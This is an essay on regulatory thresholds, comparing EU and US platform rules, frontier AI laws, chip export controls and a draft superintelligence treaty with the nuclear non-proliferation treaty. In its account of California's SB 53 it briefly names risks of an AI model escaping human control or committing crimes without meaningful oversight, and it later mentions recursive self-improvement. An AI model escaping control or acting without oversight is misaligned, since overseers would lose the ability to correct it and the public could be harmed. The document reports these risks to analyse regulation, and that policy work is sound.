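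Amazon, by contrast, accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but objected to the threshold itself. Its spokesperson told Brussels Signal (2023) that the law was designed for very large companies that earn their revenue mainly from advertising and distribute speech and information. Amazon also complained that the list included none of the largest retailers in individual European countries.

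Under EU law, equal treatment means treating comparable cases alike and different cases differently, unless there is an objective reason not to. Applying this principle to Amazon's case on 19 November 2025, the General Court held that the law could put a shop in the same class as a social network and could treat a large marketplace differently from a smaller one. According to the press office of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), very large marketplaces may also pose systemic risks, and the line at 45 million is "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate" because such platforms may expose many people to illegal content. The judges accepted that the duties could be expensive and interfered with Amazon's freedom to run its business, but found the interference justified.

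This is a lenient version of the test of whether a classification fits its purpose. The judges gave lawmakers broad discretion and looked only for obvious mistakes, so the rulings do not show that 45 million users is the best measure of danger. A user count measures a platform's reach, not how risky each visit is. In a hypothetical case, a careful shop that sells something dangerous to one in a million of its 80 million customers endangers 80 people. A careless shop that does so to one in ten thousand of its 10 million customers endangers 1,000, yet it escapes the stricter duties. But regulators can count users before anyone is hurt, while the risk per visit is one of the things the audits and assessments are supposed to reveal.

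Both rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, but only on points of law. Zalando said it would appeal, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*, and AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon intended to do the same.

### The American government's complaint

American officials go further than Amazon did and accuse the EU of choosing rules that single out American firms. In July 2026, after the Commission announced a fine of nearly $1 billion on Google, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the EU "continues to target the most competitive U.S. companies". The next day, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026), President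 Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. At the end of November, a Townhall column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it formally.

The Commission replies that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", as its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Fortune (2025). After the Zalando judgment, another spokesperson pointed out that the Digital Services Act also binds European platforms, according to European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle*.

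Zalando's inclusion is a good answer to the complaint about the Digital Services Act, whose strictest class also includes the Chinese-owned TikTok, Temu and AliExpress. But Greer's statement was mainly about a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which aims to keep markets open to competitors. It forbids "gatekeepers", companies that control access to many customers, from practices such as favouring their own products. To qualify automatically, a company must have annual sales of €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, as well as a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users there.

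Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington. One of the other two, Booking, has an American parent company. ITIF calls the thresholds "reverse-engineered" to catch American firms. Most of the world's largest internet companies are American, so almost any size threshold would catch them, and the proportion alone does not prove ITIF's claim. Better evidence comes from the drafting. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the law, told the *Financial Times* that the law should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, and there was no need to include a European one just to please President Biden. The thresholds that lawmakers adopted were higher than the Commission had proposed.

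Regnier's reply doesn't address this, since a rule can apply to everyone and still have a threshold chosen with particular companies in mind. Schwab's remark doesn't settle the matter either, because he also described those companies as the biggest problem. If he was right, a law about market power should start with them. A fair test of the thresholds is whether any European company with similar power over its customers falls just below them. If one does, the complaint is much stronger.

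### Power to refuse

The American complaints resemble India's complaint about the nuclear treaty. The strength of each depends on whether the rule draws its line at a difference that matters, and this can change with the facts. Kyoto's list fitted the reasons for it fairly well in 1992 but badly by 2010, and the nuclear treaty's 1967 cutoff also fits less well than it once did. The threshold for digital platforms should remain suitable for longer because companies can cross it in both directions and it is tied to the EU's population.

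The strong objectors are in a very different position from the non-nuclear states bound by the NPT. In *Global Climate Change*, Byrd (1998) told his colleagues that senators had joined the American delegation at Kyoto. The United States then stayed out of the protocol without facing sanctions, whereas leaving the NPT is much riskier. The burden also differs in kind, since an emissions target or an audit does not take away a means of defence.

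The United States can also punish those who make the rules. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. According to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, Washington now opposes a similar proposed EU tax on companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe. India had no comparable threat to back its objections in Geneva, and the nuclear treaty's dividing line did not change.

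A strong party needs less sympathy, but its objection can still be right. American companies have no vote in the European Parliament, so European lawmakers may give too little weight to costs that fall mainly on foreigners, as critics say the nuclear powers did when they drafted the NPT. A fixed list of who is bound can also outlast the balance of power that justified it. For example, Portugal had a binding emissions target in the Kyoto Protocol's second period, while China had none.

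## AI rules that bind only the largest developers

The European Union and three American states have adopted laws that put their heaviest duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models, much as the Digital Services Act does with the largest platforms. All four laws use a compute threshold, and the American ones add a revenue threshold.

### The lines in force

The United States first used a compute threshold in AI policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

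The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the main American one. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, providers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk only "exceptionally" and must supply the evidence themselves. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the stricter class. When it considers adding a model below the threshold to that class, it applies criteria from an annex to the Act. The criteria, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the size and quality of its training data, and the kinds of input and output it handles.

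The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object in time. Article 51, in the European Commission's version as amended to July 2026, still contains the original 10^25.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has two tiers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The first covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident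 must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

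New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, makes large developers pay the running costs of the office that supervises them, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

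Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The law copies the other two states' definitions but adds a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It takes effect in January 2027, although large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and begin audits.

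| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Who can move the line | Commission | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

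Congress has passed no equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

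### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A developer above an AI threshold gives up much less than a non-nuclear state under the NPT, which gives up a weapon that its rivals may have. The developer may keep building more powerful models if it documents how it manages their risks and reports what goes wrong. In New York and Illinois the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the fullest duties begin. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large is serious, but it doesn't leave the company defenceless against a competitor.

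The companies bound by these rules are also the ones most able to pay for compliance. Their smaller rivals have less paperwork, but they have no privilege comparable to a nuclear arsenal, because the rules don't forbid large developers from doing anything that smaller ones are allowed to do.

The class of large developers is also open to new members. A start-up enters the American upper tier when its models and revenue grow large enough, and it leaves if its revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. Nobody needs permission to become a large AI developer, whereas India sought admission to the NPT's favoured class of nuclear-weapon states and could not get it.

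These companies cannot invoke sovereign equality, because states create them by granting them legal personality and can attach conditions to it. They can still invoke equal treatment, as Zalando and Amazon did without success, and they have procedural rights. According to EUR-Lex, before the Commission fines a provider, it must notify the company of its preliminary findings and let it respond with evidence. A non-nuclear state that thinks the 1967 date is arbitrary has no right to a similar hearing.

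Finally, legislatures can change the threshold without the consent of those it favours. New York did this before its law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the cost test with the revenue test. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check.

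All these thresholds stay in force unless someone acts, though, and a federal law could take away the states' power to act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author had not yet agreed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a federal proposal's three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

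### Newsom's veto

These differences address a complaint about status, but a company or a member of the public can still object that the line is in the wrong place. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made that objection when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors.

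Newsom gave two main reasons. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict rules to a large model that answered customers' questions but none to a smaller one that made decisions about patients.

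His second reason is less persuasive for the dangers the bill aimed at. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can misuse a model meant for customer service. The risk then depends on what the model can do and how well the developer guards it, and a rule about hospitals would not address either.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which sets its threshold at the same number of operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states. He may still have objected to that threshold, but SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a mistake about which models it covers does less harm than it would have under the vetoed bill. The legislature also conceded his first point. One of the law's findings, in AGORA's copy, is that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that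 more legislation may then be needed.

### Counting operations

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the technical case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better algorithms and further training can make a small model outperform a large one.

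One of her examples is Falcon 180B, released in 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B surpassed the next year. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B. Both were far below the regulatory thresholds, so the example shows that compute is an unreliable way to rank models, but not that either law missed a dangerous one.

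Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that is adjusted as the field changes, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Her employer sold language models and had a stake in the outcome, but the comparison is valid regardless of who makes it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this criticism but still defend the thresholds as a first filter. They argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but should not use it alone to decide what developers must do about them. False alarms are similarly acceptable in medical screening if a better test follows, but a doctor should not operate based on the screening result alone.

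The case for compute thresholds rests on practical advantages. More compute has usually produced more capable models. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is still time to prepare, and outsiders can partly check the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold automatically leaves out universities and small companies.

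The EU's law fits this account fairly well, since it provides ways to correct errors on both sides of the threshold. The American laws provide none. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations is entirely exempt even if it can help build a weapon, while a harmless model at 1.1 × 10^26 counts as a frontier model. The American laws therefore depend more on compute being a good proxy for danger, though they require less.

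What counts toward the compute threshold is open to dispute. The EU's figure includes fine-tuning (a later round of training) and the compute a provider uses to generate artificial training data, according to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Californian law also counts fine-tuning, but a company is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough compute itself to cross the threshold. A small company that downloads someone else's published model and trains away its safeguards would use only a tiny fraction of that amount.

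Neither count includes the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Since late 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens rules based on training compute. Two copies of the same model fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one has a thousand times as long to think and so may achieve far more.

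### A capability that falls below the line

Suppose the first model that can usefully help someone make a pathogen is trained with 10^25 operations. As algorithms improve, later developers can match its capability with less compute. The table shows how much they need if algorithms become three or six times as efficient each year.

| Years later | Three times a year | Six times a year |
|---|---|---|
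| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, the developer needs a ninth of the original compute at the slower rate and a thirty-sixth at the faster one. The capability is as dangerous as before, but a model trained to have it no longer meets the EU's presumption. A capability that first needed 5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the American threshold in about eighteen months at the slower rate and eleven months at the faster one.

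The slower rate is realistic. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls by a factor of just under three each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, so a factor of six each year is slightly faster than their fastest estimate.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, fell below the EU's compute threshold even though its developers reported results comparable to those of the leading American models. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released twenty-one months earlier. One pair of models cannot establish how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling, and OpenAI alleged that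 DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, which would be a different way of saving compute.

Lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve would catch models that a fixed threshold misses. But even a fixed threshold catches more models each year, because the largest developers keep using more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would catch only about fifteen new models a year.

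Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model that can help make a pathogen, it should fall, perhaps far enough to include hundreds of ordinary developers. If it is meant to monitor the most advanced models, where new dangers first appear, it should rise. European and Californian legislators mostly chose the second purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the class of models under stricter rules to change, partly because society may adapt to increasingly advanced models.

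Binding only the largest developers is defensible if the first developer's experience helps everyone prepare for the later ones. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that rising efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets the biggest spenders reach new ones, so the biggest spenders usually encounter each danger first. If they must report the dangers they find, hospitals and software companies get some warning before cheaper models catch up. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer with ten times the compute is about two years ahead.

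Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past improvements helped large models far more than small ones. That would give defenders more time than the table suggests. The extra time does not help if defenders waste it, or if there is no defence against a capability. In the second case, a frontier threshold only delays when unregulated developers acquire the capability.

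### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies based on characteristics such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they consider come from how the whole company behaves, such as whether it protects its models from theft or how it uses unreleased ones. Rules attached to individual models handle these risks awkwardly and become outdated whenever developers find a new way to improve a model.

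A spending threshold is also harder to avoid. A company might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to escape a compute threshold, but it could not stay below a spending threshold without giving up much of its research.

The three state laws partly do this by adding a revenue test to the compute test, but revenue is a worse measure than spending. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. If such a company trained a frontier model, it would have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents but would not need a safety framework. New York's original test, based on computing costs, would have covered the company. The revenue test can also be too broad because it counts the income of affiliates, so a retailer's AI subsidiary counts as "large" however little it spends on AI.

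The revenue threshold serves to protect small companies, which is a separate aim from finding dangerous ones. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes a finding that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That finding does not cover a poor company on the frontier, which may be less able than a rich one to afford good security.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has the same weakness as a compute threshold when a capability becomes cheap to reproduce. A company spending a few million dollars could reproduce the dangerous model of three years ago and still not be covered by the rules. Their proposal is therefore better suited to supervising the leading developers than to containing the same capabilities once smaller developers can reproduce them.

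### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems. If the danger is expert-level help with a biological weapon, a rule can apply to any model that can provide that help, regardless of its size or developer. The rule would then still cover the right models as algorithms improve.

But a regulator has to find out which models have the capability. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, but it can test for the capability only once the model exists. By then employees may be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. A high score is good evidence that a model has a capability, but a test can miss an ability that a patient user would find, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

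A rule based purely on capability would also impose testing on the small developers that compute thresholds exempt. If 300 companies each released a model and only five of the models could be dangerous, all 300 would need testing to find the five. Heim and Koessler's filter reduces this burden by selecting only the largest models for testing, but it would miss a dangerous small one.

American law already combines the two, but it lets developers set the second threshold themselves. Under all three state laws, a large frontier developer's published framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, assesses its own models against them, and decides what to do if a model crosses one. It can also change the framework later. California requires only that it publish a materially altered framework within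 30 days and justify the change. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with the law.

The developer has good access to the model and usually the best technical staff. But it also has a launch date, investors and competitors, so an inconvenient result would hurt its interests. The nuclear treaty has a similar weakness with the nuclear-weapon states it favours, where inspections are voluntary. Under the AI laws, the developers who bear the obligations check themselves, which lightens their burden but gives the public weaker assurance.

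Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's audit as a move beyond documents that companies write about themselves. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted material, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law requires, including following its own framework, so a company that set its thresholds far too high could pass.

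Public bodies could test the models. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Paypers reports that New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help to review companies' frameworks. Such a centre needs enough money and access to keep up with the developers, and it has to recruit people who could earn several times as much working for them.

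Rules can also apply based on what a developer does with its models. According to Lau and colleagues, the reworked FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. A company could not control whether it meets this criterion by choosing favorable capability tests. But someone would still have to define "little", and the evidence is inside the company.

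### How developers shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Critics describe two opposite forms of it in AI. In one, large developers want strict rules because these keep smaller rivals out of the market. In the other, large developers weaken the rules meant for them.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the first accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. But that law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its most expensive duties, and most start-ups never train a model with close to 10^26 operations. A company trying to burden its small rivals would have wanted much lower thresholds. The accusation is more plausible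 if the company harmed is a young one just above both thresholds, which has to write its first safety framework when its older competitors already have theirs.

The older competitors already have safety frameworks because the legislature based the requirement on their existing practice. SB 53's findings describe voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established. This made the law easy for those companies to accept. The law still had some public value, because a company that breaks its published framework now risks a penalty, where breaking a voluntary promise risked only embarrassment.

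The evidence for the second kind of capture is stronger. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for changes before giving the bill guarded approval. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that pressure from the technology industry led to a final text with lighter duties than the legislature had passed. The amendments removed a ban on large developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that they also lowered the penalties, cutting the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

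In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul also objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Matching California's law made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it did not require lowering the penalty or dropping the ban, so her explanation covers only part of what changed.

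European governments did something similar for companies they hoped would grow. In November 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France was home to Mistral, then one of Europe's most promising AI companies. The compromise reached a month later imposed binding duties, but reserved the heaviest for models above a threshold that few, if any, European models had crossed. From Washington, this looks like favoritism toward European companies. But the threshold would also have been reasonable if the aim was to cover only that year's most capable models, and it is hard to distinguish the two motives by looking at the result.

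Developers will take part in writing these rules because they know things about their models that officials don't. Legislators can limit the harm from this by consulting others and publishing what each side asked for. About a thousand people took part when the European Commission organised a code of practice to spell out the AI Act's duties. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that model providers had better access to the drafters than everyone else.

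The public has the most to lose from a weak rule, because people who have no duties under it still hope it will protect them. If a model helps someone attack a water supply, they cannot escape the harm by leaving the market. An American developer that finds New York's law too strict has lawyers and lobbyists in Albany and, as a last resort, can withdraw its models from the state.

A threshold can even privilege the strong, as the one in the nuclear treaty does. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that became law in July. The bill would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also meet those conditions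 by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Developers of smaller models would have no such protection, and people injured by the shielded developer's frontier model would lose their usual claim for negligence.

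## AI controls that hold other countries below the frontier

The European and American AI laws put their heaviest duties on the developers who are ahead. Export controls on AI chips and some proposed AI treaties instead limit what countries that are behind can buy or build. They therefore invite India's complaint about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that the states with a dangerous technology are denying it to everyone else.

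### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited where companies could send the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. The rule exempted 18 allies, capped exports to about 120 countries and banned exports to adversaries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

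*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the three tiers. The first contained close allies such as Britain, Japan and Germany, which could buy as many chips as they liked. The third contained countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The second contained all other countries, so India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen.

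Each second-tier country could import up to the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100s, then the standard AI chip, between 2025 and the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 did not count towards this limit. A company from a second-tier country could apply for a larger allowance, rising to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, if it met strict security requirements and cut its supply ties with China. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

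The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". CSIS interprets the aim less favorably, as keeping the second tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10^26 operations. It describes a second aim of stopping chips from reaching China through other countries.

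The chip cap alone would not have kept a determined government below 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that, a country that put its whole allowance into one project would reach 10^26 in about two months. But a second-tier country could have kept improving and still fallen further behind, because its allowance was fixed until the end of 2027 while the largest training runs were growing four to five times a year, by an Epoch AI estimate from 2024. By CSIS's conversion, the allowance would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

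### What the second tier objected to

The first tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. On the day the White House announced the rule, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states were among those left out, despite their support for American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS suggests an unofficial second test of whether a country's own export controls were strong enough to stop chips leaking to China.

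That test is somewhat related to the danger, but the tiers reflected it only roughly. Malaysia's data centres were expected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to lease 628 megawatts of that. An American official could reasonably worry about this, but Switzerland's placement is harder to explain. The rule also had no published standard that a country could meet to move up a tier. CSIS recommended adding one, along with a yearly review of the caps.

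Defenders of the rule replied that it would affect few countries, because more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the first tier. Some second-tier countries gained, since buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for every chip. CSIS answers that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

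Second-tier countries had a weaker legal case than the non-nuclear states, because the United States had not promised to sell anyone chips and governments routinely decide what their companies may export. But American controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and CSIS judged that China's Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia. A country that Washington refused could not easily buy elsewhere, so American export decisions worked much like limits on other countries' AI programmes.

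### From tiers to individual deals

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and undermined American diplomatic relations, and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" instead, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the Bureau planned a replacement but gave no date or content for it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the change allowed more cooperation with countries the rule would have limited, while requiring companies to check more carefully that technology did not reach American adversaries.

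The older controls on China, which began in October 2022, survived the change of president, but the American government has bargained over them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A month earlier, the government had authorised large sales of Nvidia's newest chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both formerly in the second tier.

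Such deals make it easier for a country to improve its position, especially if it has money to invest or something else Washington wants. They also make favouritism harder to detect. Poland could read the Diffusion rule and see that France had better terms, but a government that is refused a separate deal may never learn what it would have had to offer. Its complaint becomes more like Pakistan's after the nuclear suppliers made an exception for India alone. The sale to China is also hard to reconcile with the security argument, since taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army.

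### Models for chosen organisations

A developer can also withhold the model itself. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI limited the full cyberattack capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests.

The safety case for giving chosen organisations first access is strong. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them as easily as it helps defenders repair them. If the chosen organisations first use it to repair widely used software, everyone who installs the updates is safer, including people in countries without access to the model.

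But a power company in Kenya or Peru may run software that nobody else uses, so repairs to common products will not protect it. If a similar model later leaks or a rival releases one, attackers will have the tool before the company has had time to prepare. Its government's grievance would be about security, so it would be closer to a non-nuclear state's grievance than to a complaint about slow data-centre construction. It would also be against a private AI company, which does not owe foreign governments a hearing or an explanation. Published criteria, and access for the cyber-defence agencies of countries that meet them, would address much of the grievance without a general release.

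### A cap on every country

A treaty could avoid choosing between countries by setting the same limit for all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI much smarter than humans could kill everyone.

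Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. No one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would pass 10^22 operations in 18 days but take five years to reach 10^24. A secret project of that size could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but not the ban. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

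These limits apply equally to the United States and Uruguay, but the two countries do not have equal power over the system. An executive council makes the main decisions by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Each can veto the technical staff's proposals. Inspectors from both countries must attend every monitored training run in the world and approve it in writing, so either country could stop a Brazilian laboratory from training a medium-sized model.

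Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that nothing will work without these two countries, and that an agreement few parties must approve can change quickly when the technology does. The council can grow, and its members pay the regular budget. But staying outside the agreement would be much harder than staying outside the NPT. Non-parties would lose access to AI chips, and if they worked towards superintelligence they could face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt their projects.

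### Why equal limits have unequal effects

The draft lets countries keep using existing models, including some above the cap. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

Suppose one country's companies have a model trained with 10^26 operations when the treaty takes effect, and its neighbour's have none. The first country keeps its model and may refine it with further runs of up to 10^23 operations each. The neighbour may train a new model with at most 10^24 operations, a hundredth of what the first country's model used. The treaty treats the two countries differently because of what one of them did before a certain date, as with the nuclear tests before 1967.

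Better algorithms would normally close this gap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the neighbour could make up a hundredfold difference in a little over four years. But the draft restricts the research needed to do this. The restriction has a good safety reason, because the same progress would let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the cap allows, but it also preserves the ranking of countries on the day of signature. The leaders would also keep their engineers and data centres.

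Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, narrow the gap between countries at the frontier and those held below it. A latecomer could start from these models, so its disadvantage would be how far the best downloadable models trail the best private ones.

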